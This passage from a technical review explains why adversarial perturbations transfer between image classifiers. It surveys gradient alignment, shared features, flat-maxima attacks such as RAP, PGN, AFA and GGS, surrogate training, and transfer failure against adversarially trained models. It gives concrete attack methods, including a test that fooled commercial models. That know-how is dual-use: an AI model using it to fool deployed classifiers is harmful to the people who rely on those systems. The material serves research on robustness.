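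The practical remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between outputs. Without the reset, that method collapsed in half its runs. With it, four runs averaged 50.45 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as multi-step training. Only one of the four runs triggered a reset, and it finished at 50.61 per cent. When Pan raised the threshold to 10 points, the same run reset one epoch later, to an average that had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.94 per cent.

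Resets could not fix plain FGSM training, because its average eventually drifts as well. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53 per cent. In one failed run of the underlying method, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared, so the check that triggers the reset would have missed the failure.

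## Why does a perturbation made on one model fool another?

A transfer attack uses the surrogate's gradient in place of the target's. Even slight agreement between the two gradients can be enough, because its effect adds up over an image's many input values and can change the target's loss by a large amount. The competing explanations of transfer mostly concern why the gradients agree.

### What a slight agreement is worth

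Write g for the target's input gradient and ĝ for the surrogate's. To first order, a sign step computed on the surrogate changes the target's loss by

ε g·sign(ĝ)

Each value where the two gradients have the same sign adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, and each value where they differ subtracts it. In a white-box attack every sign agrees, and the gain is ε‖g‖₁. If the signs agree on a share p of the values, and this agreement does not depend on the size of gᵢ, the expected gain from the transferred step is

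(2p − 1) ε‖g‖₁

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values. Suppose p = 0.55, so the two models' gradients have the same sign on about 82,800 of them. The transferred step then keeps 10 per cent of the white-box gain. A step with random signs would typically move the loss up or down by about ε‖g‖₂. If the entries of g follow a Gaussian distribution, that is 0.32 per cent of the white-box gain, so the transferred step's gain is about thirty times the size of the change random signs typically cause.

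A transferred step that keeps 10 per cent of the white-box gain in loss causes an error only if that gain is large enough. If an error requires the loss to rise by 1.5, the step succeeds when the white-box gain is 20, since the loss rises by 2, and fails when the gain is 5, since the loss rises by only 0.5.

The calculation assumes that the target's loss is close to linear across the perturbation budget, and that the two models' gradient signs agree as often on small entries as on large ones. The second assumption can be badly misleading. In the four-value example, with g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.05) and ε = 0.1, a perturbation from a surrogate that gets only the first sign right still raises the target's loss by 0.015, while one from a surrogate that gets only the other three right lowers it by the same amount.

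Real agreement can be much weaker than 55 per cent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared the gradients of five ImageNet classifiers and found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04. If the entries of both gradients behave like correlated Gaussian variables, a transferred sign step keeps a share of the white-box gain equal to the cosine. At a cosine of 0.02, the step keeps 2 per cent of the gain and only 50.6 per cent of the signs agree. Such gradients are almost orthogonal, as the paper says, but their cosines are still well above the 0.0026 or so that is typical of two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

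### Gradient size, alignment and the choice of surrogate

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the same first-order gain for several norms. For a perturbation of Euclidean length ε it is

ε‖g‖₂ · cos(g, ĝ)

The length of the target's gradient determines how much a white-box attack could raise the target's loss, and the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients determines what share of that increase transfers. A third factor, which concerns only the surrogate, is how much its loss at a given point varies when it is retrained on a different sample of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may reach a peak in the loss that exists only in that one trained model.

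In their main test, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 others, and never queried the targets. They compared support vector machines (SVMs), logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. Among models of the same type, strong regularisation made the gradients smaller and white-box attacks less successful. Perturbations made on strongly regularised surrogates also transferred better on average, even when those surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. The similarity between surrogate and target gradients correlated with the ratio of transfer errors to white-box errors. The main findings also held for classifiers of Android malware.

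However, gradient size is a poor guide to how easily different types of model can be fooled. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to attack. Random forests have no useful input gradient, yet perturbations made on other models fooled them. One tree, for example, labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack changed almost every pixel slightly and raised that one from 0 to 0.028, above the threshold. In the malware test, where an attack could add at most 30 features, the forests were much harder to fool.

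### One linear classifier behind them all?

The first-order calculation doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, so its adversarial directions would also change little between samples. To fool a network, a perturbation needs only sufficient size and a positive dot product with the gradient, so a direction that works on one network would often work on another.

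"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test on MNIST of whether different models choose the same wrong digit. The test ran FGSM examples computed on a deep maxout network through a linear softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network, whose output is high only near a stored pattern. When both models in a pair were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same digit as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time, and the RBF network did 54.3 per cent of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits, chance agreement would be 11 per cent.

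These rates are consistent with a shared linear component, but they leave about 15 per cent of the joint errors with the softmax classifier unexplained, and almost half of those with the RBF network. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes or all the mistakes that transfer. The comparison also includes only images that fooled both models. Over all the images that fooled the maxout network, the RBF network gave the same answer only 16.0 per cent of the time, mostly because it made fewer errors.

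The evidence from ImageNet is less favourable. Liu and colleagues made one-step perturbations on VGG-16, an image classifier, and compared the errors of their five networks. When two networks were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 13 to 43 per cent of the time. That is far above chance with 1,000 classes, but far below the agreement on digits. Some of the agreement may come from what the noise looks like. Under an iterated attack on VGG-16, "jigsaw puzzle" was one of the two most common wrong labels for all five networks.

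Liu and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, which push an image towards a wrong class chosen by the attacker. These perturbations made the surrogate choose that class every time, but other networks chose it in at most 4 per cent of cases. They conclude that alignment with a common weight vector does not explain transfer between ImageNet models. The cosines they measured do rule out a close resemblance to one linear classifier, but they don't rule out a weak shared component, which may be enough to push an image out of its correct class without determining which class it ends up in.

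### Large regions that overlap

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked in how many independent directions an image can be perturbed to cause an error. If the adversarial examples around each image fill a region with many dimensions, the regions of two models are more likely to overlap.

Tramèr and colleagues look for mutually orthogonal perturbations that each raise the loss by at least a chosen amount. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation of length ε does this if its cosine with the gradient is at least some value α. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of mutually orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² such directions can exist. They prove that this bound can be reached, after rounding down to a whole number, as long as the input has at least that many values. For example, if an attack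 needs only a fifth of the largest possible gain, there are 25 orthogonal directions that work. They constructed such sets for various values of α, tried every perturbation on the model, and kept the set with the most successes.

| MNIST networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random points in the spanned region that fool the surrogate | Random points that fool the target |
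|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

For the max norm, Tramèr and colleagues give a similar construction in their work on ensemble adversarial training. It produces k orthogonal patterns of +1 and −1, each of which agrees with the sign of the gradient on a share ½(1 + 1/√k) of the values. With k = 100 that share is 55 per cent, the figure used above. A surrogate can therefore point in any of many different directions and still be moderately useful.

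The overlap is real, but it is not fully separate from the linear explanation. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance D from the image, a perturbation of length ε can cross it in about (ε/D)² orthogonal directions. By this formula, 44 directions mean only that ε is 6.7 times D. The tests allowed large perturbations, with a Euclidean length of 5, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The convolutional networks shared only about two directions on average, so it is hard to call their common region large.

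Tramèr and colleagues compared models' decision boundaries more directly, by moving away from each image in a fixed direction and recording where each model changed its answer. Between two undefended neural networks, the boundaries were 0.32 apart on average in the adversarial direction, while the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the image. A perturbation that goes about a fifth further than needed to fool the surrogate therefore typically fools both models. This fits an early finding by Szegedy and colleagues that perturbations just large enough to fool the first model transferred poorly, but transferred much better when enlarged. The boundaries were also close in random directions and in the direction of another class, so the resemblance between models isn't limited to adversarial inputs. The gaps were much larger for perturbations made on an SVM.

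### The same fragile features

Models trained on the same task may have similar decision boundaries because they rely on the same patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, reports the argument that classifiers that depend on the same weak features are fooled by the same adversarial examples, which alter those features.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that a perturbation computed from the data alone, without a surrogate model, can transfer. For models that separate 3s from 7s, they computed the average 3 and the average 7, then shifted every test image by a length of 4 in the direction of the other digit's average. Accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent for a linear model, from 99.3 to 51 per cent for a quadratic model, from 99.3 to 43 per cent for a fully connected network, and from 99.9 to 76 per cent for a convolutional network.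 The correct digit was still obvious to a person, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

They then altered the data so that two models would learn different features. In every image of a 3 they gave two central pixels opposite signs, and in every image of a 7 the same sign. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel alone indicates the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product. On the original digits, perturbations had transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60 per cent of the time. On the altered digits both models were still easy to fool, the quadratic one by changing whether the two pixels' signs matched, but neither model's perturbation worked on the other. Two fragile models therefore share adversarial examples only if they are fragile in the same features.

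Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) carried out the best-known experiment on this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to the next class in the list, and relabelled it as that class, so that an image of a dog, for example, was labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on these images alone. To a person, practically every new label is wrong, so a network that learned from what a person sees would get almost every ordinary test image wrong. The new network classified about 44 per cent of them correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

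The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class and that a second network can learn. This explains transfer without requiring the networks to be linear. Networks trained on similar data learn the same predictive but fragile patterns, and an attack that changes those patterns fools all of them. The experiment does not show that every adversarial perturbation works this way, or how much of a typical one consists of shared patterns. The low cosines between different networks' ImageNet gradients suggest that much of each gradient is specific to its network.

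### A lower bound on transfer

*TRS* (2021), named after a method for training several models that do not share adversarial examples, gives a formal version of the argument from gradients. It considers a targeted attack of Euclidean length at most ε, with a surrogate F and a target G. The probability that both models classify the original image correctly and both assign the attacked image to the chosen class is at least

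(1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S)

- 1 − α is the probability that the attack fools the surrogate.
- η_F and η_G are the two models' error rates on ordinary images.
- S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients, over all inputs and labels. The last term is zero if the gradients always point the same way.
- c_F and c_G compare each model's loss before and after the attack. For each image, one takes the lowest loss over all classes after the attack, subtracts the loss for the chosen class before it, and divides by the length of the gradient. c_F is the largest such value for the surrogate, after adding ½βε² to the loss difference. c_G is the smallest for the target, after subtracting ½βε².
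- β is the greatest rate at which the gradient of either model can change, so a smaller β means a smoother model.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) restates the bound for untargeted attacks and uses it to guide the choice of surrogate. The surrogate should be accurate and have a smooth loss, its gradients should resemble the target's, and the attack should reliably fool it. The paper also replaces β with a measurable quantity, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the data.

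The bound gives no useful numerical guarantee, even in the easiest case of two identical models that make no errors on ordinary images. Every attack that fools one fools the other, so the true probability of transfer is at least 1 − α. The gradients are identical, which removes the last term of the bound. But c_F is a maximum with the curvature added and c_G is a minimum with the curvature subtracted, so c_F is at least as large as c_G. As long as c_G + ε is positive, the remaining fraction is then at least 1 − α, and the bound is zero or negative. A ReLU network also has no finite β, because its gradient jumps. The Hessian at the data misses those jumps, and the proof needs a limit on curvature all the way from the original image to the attacked one.

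The companion upper bound in *TRS* is more informative for smooth models. It divides the sum of the two models' average losses on ordinary data by

ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − βε²

where ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen class on an original image, B caps the length of the gradients, and S̄ is the highest cosine between them. Suppose the average losses add up to 0.2, ℓ_min is 5, εB is 2 and βε² is 0.1. The probability of transfer is then at most 22 per cent for models with identical gradients and 13 per cent for models with orthogonal ones. If βε² rises to 1, the limit for orthogonal gradients goes up to 34 per cent. Orthogonal gradients do not prevent transfer on their own, because two jagged boundaries can run close together and still be at right angles almost everywhere.

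In an experiment on MNIST, an ensemble of three networks trained only to have orthogonal gradients had 0.0 per cent accuracy under 50-step PGD at a budget of 0.1, even though such networks would be expected to resist a common perturbation. Adding a penalty on the size of the gradients at the training images raised accuracy to 73.4 per cent, and penalising the largest gradients near those images raised it to 93.0 per cent. These penalties also make each network more robust by itself, so reduced transfer can't explain all of the improvement.

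### Smooth surrogates and similar surrogates

Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness and gradient similarity for surrogates trained in different ways, and compared both with how well attacks transferred. The table shows part of their results for PGD at 8/255, averaged over four targets. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Mixup trains on blends of two images, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights around which the training loss is flat.

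| How the surrogate was trained | Transfer success, CIFAR-10 | Transfer success, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.1% | 27.1% |
| Heavy Mixup | 33.5% | 9.9% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 95.0% | 67.9% |
| SAM | 97.1% | 52.1% |
| SAM and a penalty on the scores' input derivatives | 98.4% | 77.3% |

Zhang and colleagues found that mixup and the other data augmentations they tried made the surrogate models' gradients less similar to the targets', which they attribute to the change in the training data. Penalties on input derivatives smoothed the loss most, while sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) gave the best gradient similarity. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

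Smoothness alone therefore doesn't identify the best surrogate, contrary to a simple reading of Demontis and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the SAM surrogate was less smooth than the one with the gradient penalty but transferred better, at 76 per cent against 60 per cent for perturbations of 4/255. On ImageNette, the order was reversed. Adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but its gradients less similar to a standard target's, so it helps against such targets only when the perturbation budget used in training is small. This evidence is correlational, since each training method changes more about a network than its smoothness and gradient similarity.

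### Why more steps can transfer worse

In early tests, attacks that were stronger on the surrogate were unexpectedly weaker on the target. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked Inception-v3 with a budget of 16/255. One sign step fooled it on 72 per cent of images, and ten steps fooled it on all of them. The same perturbations fooled Inception-v4 on 28 per cent of images with one step and only 23 per cent with ten.

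The usual explanation for why a multi-step attack fails to transfer is that it overfits the surrogate. The first step follows the gradient at the original image, part of which the target shares. Later steps follow the gradient at points reached by climbing the surrogate's loss, where local details of that surface matter more. The surrogate's loss keeps rising, but the share of gradient signs that match the target's may fall. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues found that a 100-step attack with very small perturbations, about 1.2 to 1.6 units of the 0–255 pixel range on average, fooled its own network on every image, while the other networks still classified 92 per cent of the images correctly. When they plotted the decision regions around one image, VGG-16's correct region contained a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked, so a perturbation that ends in the hole can't transfer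 to them.

Part of the disadvantage may simply be length, since iterated steps leave some values short of the limit. Liu and colleagues compared attacks of nearly equal length, at about 23 units per value. Averaged over all pairs of networks, the figures show how many images remained correctly classified, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Perturbation | Own network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
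| 100 iterated steps | 0% | 20% |
| One step along the gradient | 3% | 18% |
| One step along its sign | 7% | 27% |
| Gaussian noise | – | 77% |

With perturbations of equal length, the iterated attack transferred better than the sign step and almost as well as the plain gradient step. The test used only 100 images and much larger perturbations than usual, so it does not rule out overfitting.

### Keeping what the models share

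Momentum changes an iterated attack so that it follows a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest one:

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁, then x ← clip(x + α · sign(m))

Here g is the surrogate's gradient at the current point, and μ determines how quickly older gradients fade. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value alternates between +1 and −0.8. Without momentum, the value moves up and down by the same amount and is back where it started after ten steps. With μ = 1, the running sum is 1, 0.2, 1.2, 0.4 and so on. The sum stays positive, so every step moves the value up until it reaches its limit. Momentum favours directions that persist along the path over those that depend on one point, and it also uses more of the budget.

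In tests by Dong and colleagues, adding momentum raised the success rate of ten-step perturbations on Inception-v4 from 23 to 49 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for a single step. The perturbations still fooled Inception-v3, the model they were made on, every time. The gain was smaller in the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, about 11 points on average. Momentum may also help the attack escape narrow peaks and end at a flat maximum, but higher success rates alone don't show that it does.

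An attacker can also average over models instead of steps. If five networks have gradients of equal length and every pair has a cosine of 0.02, the average gradient of four of them has a cosine of 0.039 with the fifth, because the parts specific to each network partly cancel. Liu and colleagues attacked four of their networks together and tested the result on the one they had left out. At a distortion of about 17 units, smaller than in the tests above, the fifth network still classified an average of 21 per cent of images correctly after one step along the combined gradient, and 3 per cent after one hundred steps. Extra steps therefore hurt transfer mainly when all of them increase the loss of a single model. Targeted attacks, which had almost never transferred from a single network, produced the chosen class on the fifth network for 11 to 46 per cent of images, although with larger perturbations.

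## Do perturbations at flat maxima transfer better?

An attacker who transfers a perturbation cannot see the target's loss surface. If that surface is roughly a shifted or distorted copy of the surrogate's, a perturbation in the middle of a broad region of high loss should still cause a high loss on the target, while one on a narrow peak may not. Many transfer attacks since 2022 therefore search for flat maxima, which are perturbed inputs where the loss is high and stays high nearby.

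Suppose an attack can change a single pixel value by up to 0.1 in either direction, and a loss above 2 means the model makes an error. The surrogate's loss has a narrow peak at −0.05, which is 5 high and falls by 2 for every 0.01 of distance, and a broad peak at +0.05, which is 4 high and falls by 0.4 per 0.01. An attack that maximises the surrogate's loss ends at the narrow peak. If the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted 0.02 to the right, it is 1 at −0.05 and 3.2 at +0.05. Both perturbations fool the surrogate, but only the one at the broad peak fools the target.

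If the shift were only 0.005, the narrow peak would still be the better choice, with a loss of 4 against 3.8. Flatness therefore matters more when the two models differ more. The argument also assumes that the target has a matching peak, because a flat region on the surrogate doesn't help without one.

### Flattening the input or the weights

The simplest way to favour broad peaks is to average the gradients over several copies of the image, each with different random noise added. This smooths out local roughness in the loss surface, which Wu and others found in 2018 harms transfer, according to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025). If the loss in the example is zero away from the peaks, averaging it over shifts of up to 0.03 reduces the narrow peak from 5 to about 2.1 and the broad one from 4 to 3.4.

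Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), from 2022, maximises the lowest loss near the perturbed image. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. A short inner attack searches for the small extra change that lowers the loss most. RAP then computes the gradient at that low point and uses it to update the perturbed image itself. With a search radius of 0.02, the lowest loss is 1 around the narrow peak and 3.2 around the broad one, so RAP would select the broad peak.

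PGN, the attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), penalises the length of the gradient. The exact derivative of this penalty needs the Hessian, but a finite difference gives a cheap substitute. If the penalty has weight λ and the difference uses a small distance k, the direction of the update is approximately

(1 − λ/k) ∇L(x) + (λ/k) ∇L(x − k∇L(x)/‖∇L(x)‖)

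This is a weighted average of the gradient at x and the gradient at a point slightly downhill from x. PGN computes it at several random points around the image and averages the results, so in practice the method resembles both gradient averaging and RAP.

These three methods look for flatness in the input. Large geometric vicinity (LGV), presented at ECCV 2022, works on the weights instead. According to *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023), it trains the surrogate for a few more epochs with a high learning rate and collects versions of the model along the way. The perturbation then has to work on many neighbouring sets of weights. SAM also flattens the loss over the weights, but while training a single surrogate.

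### Points that only look flat

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that RAP and PGN can both settle on points that only look flat. RAP measures flatness by the largest fall in loss within some radius, so if the radius is too small, a narrow peak counts as flat. In their example, with a radius of 0.002, the lowest loss is 4.6 around the narrow peak and 3.92 around the broad one, so RAP would wrongly choose the narrow one. PGN looks for small gradients, so it may stop on a small level patch surrounded by steep slopes, for instance where the loss saturates.

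The complaint about PGN can't apply to an exact version of its measure, which would use the largest gradient length within a given Euclidean radius. Within that radius, the loss can't fall by more than the radius times that length, so if the length is small, there is no steep drop. PGN can miss a steep slope only if the slope lies outside the radius or if none of the few random points it samples is steep.

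As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose AFA, which combines the two measures. For each of 20 random samples, it computes one gradient at the sample and three at points a short step away. An early version could reverse direction after about seven steps, so they added the three neighbouring gradients to the update. With the published settings and pixel values from 0 to 1, each of the four gradients has a weight of about 1, while the terms that measure flatness have weights of about 0.0016. AFA is therefore almost a plain average of gradients, so its success is weak evidence for the new measure of flatness.

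Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*. They argue that stepping straight down the current gradient leads to an unusually sharp spot, and that raising the loss there has little effect on the rest of the surface. Their attack, ResPA, subtracts a running average of past gradients from the current gradient and looks for the low point along the difference. They argue that this difference stays small in flat regions, but the attack rescales it to a fixed length, so only its direction affects the search.

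In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) accept that PGN finds flat regions but object that the maxima it reaches have lower loss. Their gradient-guided sampling (GGS) also averages gradients at random nearby points, but it chooses each point in the direction of the sign of the previous gradient. It therefore samples toward higher loss, whereas RAP and PGN sample toward lower loss.

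The table compares these attacks, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The averages exclude the surrogate, unlike the papers' own averages for ResPA and GGS.

| Study | Targets | Momentum (MI-FGSM) | RAP | PGN | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | Not listed | 55.2% | 72.3% | AFA, 74.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | 7 | 59.9% | Not listed | 81.9% | ResPA, 82.4% |
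| Niu and colleagues | 8 | 28.6% | 46.1% | 73.8% | GGS, 79.9% |

ResPA's advantage over PGN is very small. Counting the surrogate among the targets, it is 0.4 points when the surrogate is ResNet-50, 0.3 when it is DenseNet-121 and 1.0 when it is Inception-v3. AFA's advantage grows to 5.3 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but AFA computes twice as many gradients per sample as PGN. GGS has a more consistent lead. It also did best in a test against commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o, in which the attacks used three surrogates together. On average, the commercial models correctly classified 79.2 per cent of unaltered images, 56.8 per cent of PGN's images and 47.5 per cent of GGS's.

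Much of the improvement comes from averaging alone. In the GGS study, averaging gradients at random nearby points raised transfer success from 28.6 to 63.7 per cent. Choosing the points along the sum of earlier gradients reduced it to 58.8 per cent, because the samples became too similar. GGS sampled as far as 32/255 from the image and AFA as far as 48/255, so these attacks partly test whether a perturbation survives heavy noise. OPS, the most successful attack in the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, also relies on averaging.

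All three studies also plot the loss around perturbed images to show that their attacks reach flatter maxima. The plots follow random directions, and those for AFA and ResPA show only a few images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a standard network's loss curves strongly in only a few directions around ordinary images. If the same is true around perturbed images, plots along random directions will usually miss the strongly curved ones.

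Most of the "defended" targets in these studies have weak defences. Niu and colleagues use three Inception networks with ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues found to be hardly safer than other networks from white-box attacks. Peng and colleagues use two such networks, along with filters such as JPEG compression, networks that remove noise, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. The AFA study uses similar targets. High success on these targets does not show that perturbations at flat maxima fool models with strong adversarial training. On two adversarially trained wide networks, with a budget of 4/255, Zheng and colleagues measured success rates of 17.0 and 21.9 per cent for plain I-FGSM, 16.3 and 22.0 for RAP, and 17.8 and 23.5 for PGN.

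### Flat weights and early stopping

Stopping the surrogate's training early can improve transfer. A common explanation was that networks learn robust features before fragile ones, so a fully trained surrogate relies too much on fragile features. Gubri and colleagues tested this explanation on versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had altered to contain mainly robust or mainly fragile features.

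Transfer from both kinds of surrogate peaked partway through training and then declined. This counts against the explanation, which predicts that transfer from a surrogate trained on fragile features should keep improving as training continues. A surrogate trained on ordinary images also worked best at about the same stage of training against both kinds of target.

The timing of the peak depended on the learning rate. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after 50 and 100 epochs. Transfer rose suddenly after both cuts, and for each of the ten targets it peaked between epochs 51 and 55. When they moved the cut, the peak moved with it, and there was no peak when the learning rate was constant. The loss over the weights became much flatter at each cut, then slowly sharpened again as transfer declined.

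They then compared ways of training a ResNet-50 surrogate. The table shows average success on ten targets at 4/255.

| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ordinary training | 17.81% | 56.06% |
| Early stopping | 19.97% | 70.16% |
| Average of late weights (SWA) | 20.83% | 60.26% |
| Adversarial training with tiny perturbations | 49.74% | 62.45% |
| SAM over a large neighbourhood | 48.75% | 85.50% |

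The large gain from SAM supports the case for flat weights. Surrogate accuracy doesn't explain the gain, since an ImageNet ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 67.89 per cent when trained with SAM, compared with 69.84 per cent after ordinary training. Stronger regularisation in general doesn't explain it either, since increasing weight decay, which penalises large weights, made transfer worse.

However, flatter weights did not always transfer better. Averaging weights from late in training also finds flatter solutions than ordinary training, yet on CIFAR-10 it did almost ten points worse than early stopping. SAM raised LGV's success on ImageNet at 4/255 only from 53.5 to 54.7 per cent, while it raised the success of a momentum attack from 26.8 to 59.6 per cent. The small gain from adding SAM to LGV suggests that the two methods largely have the same effect, although Gubri and colleagues regard them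 as complementary.

### Does flatness cause transfer?

In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) present the main theoretical challenge to the idea that perturbations at flat maxima transfer better. They bound the difference between the target's and the surrogate's loss on a perturbed image by the sum of three terms. The first depends on how much the two models differ on the original image, the second on the length of the surrogate's gradient at the perturbed image, and the third on the second derivatives there. The gradient can be small where the second derivatives are large, so they conclude that flatness does not guarantee transfer.

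Part of this disagreement is about what flatness means. Fan and colleagues equate it with a small gradient, but the gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, narrow or broad. Narrow and broad peaks differ in their second derivatives, and most people would call a point with large second derivatives sharp. An upper bound also cannot show that flat perturbations fail to transfer, only that this argument doesn't guarantee that they will.

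Their own attack, TPA, penalises the average gradient length around the perturbed image, much as PGN does. From ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255, TPA fooled a vision transformer on 93.5 per cent of images and RAP on 62.6 per cent, but they did not test PGN. In the ResPA study, TPA averaged 81.7 per cent and PGN 84.2 per cent from the same surrogate. These figures depend heavily on the test. With the same type of surrogate and the same budget, RAP's success rate on the transformer was 22.2 per cent in the GGS study and 25.2 per cent in the AFA study.

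Zheng and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from their own bound. Under this bound, the attack's expected failure on the target is at most its failure at the worst nearby point on the surrogates, plus a term for how differently the surrogates and targets respond to perturbations. Flatness reduces only the first term, and they call it insufficient by itself. An attacker can't compute the second term because it depends on the unknown target.

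Their experiments show no steady link between searching for flat maxima and transferring well. They attacked five surrogates together at 4/255 and tested the perturbations on standard convolutional networks. On average, plain I-FGSM succeeded on 40.4 per cent of images, RAP on 45.2, TPA on 51.2, momentum on 55.1 and PGN on 66.1. SIA, which randomly transforms different regions of the image and has no explicit flatness term, reached 82.9 per cent. Gubri and colleagues also found no advantage for RAP over momentum on an ordinary surrogate. RAP's success rate was 26.2 per cent against momentum's 26.8 at 4/255, and 42.8 against 46.3 at 8/255.

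Zheng and colleagues' new attack, DRAP, reached 80.3 per cent by searching for flat maxima on 200 sets of weights collected by fine-tuning the five surrogates. The other attacks in this comparison used only the five original models, so DRAP's lead over RAP and PGN combines the effects of flatness and more varied surrogates.

Flat weights may help transfer only indirectly. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, SAM also gave the best gradient similarity, so comparing surrogates can't separate the effect of flatness from that of gradient similarity.

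Attacks such as RAP and PGN avoid this problem, since they can use the same surrogate as the baseline attack. But they also take gradients at other points, and averaging such gradients can cancel the parts specific to the surrogate even if the flatness of the final point has no effect on transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) both acknowledge that the link between flatness and transfer lacks a theoretical explanation. A direct test would compare perturbations that differ in flatness but cause the same loss on one surrogate, and at which the surrogate's gradient matches the target's equally well.

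## Why do transferred perturbations usually fail against robust models, and when do they succeed?

The highest transfer rates come from tests on standard models, usually with a budget of 16/255. If the target has had strong adversarial training and the budget is 4/255, the same attacks rarely succeed. They succeed more often when the attacker computes the perturbation on a robust model.

### Strong attacks on strong targets

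Djilani and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks and four query attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, the budget RobustBench recommends. All the surrogates were trained normally. Most attacks used a single WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate, while BASES used ten networks, TREMBA used four, and both also queried the target. TREMBA searches among perturbation patterns a generator learned from its surrogates, and GHOST randomly rescales the surrogate's internal connections at every step. The table shows success rates on a standard ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Swin-L, a large vision transformer that was the most robust model in the study.

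| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77% | 1.68% | 0.56% |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.79% | 1.89% | 0.55% |
| GHOST | 64.53% | 1.69% | 0.49% |
| LGV | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | Close to 100% | 43.84% | 25.98% |

Another table in the study lists LGV's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 as 1.33 per cent. By either figure, adversarial training stopped nearly all of the perturbations that fooled the standard network.

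Running the attacks for more steps barely helps against robust models. At 16/255, Djilani and colleagues gave the attacks five times as many steps. On the robust ResNet-50, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 11.24 to 13.27 per cent and LGV's from 15.45 to 16.98. On Swin-L, MI-FGSM's rate rose from 3.43 to 3.61 per cent, and VMI-FGSM's fell from 5.07 to 4.64. The extra steps raise the surrogate's loss further, but they don't steer the perturbation towards a direction the target is sensitive to. A larger perturbation budget helps more. LGV's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 is 2.92 per cent at 4/255, 5.59 at 8/255 and 15.45 at 16/255.

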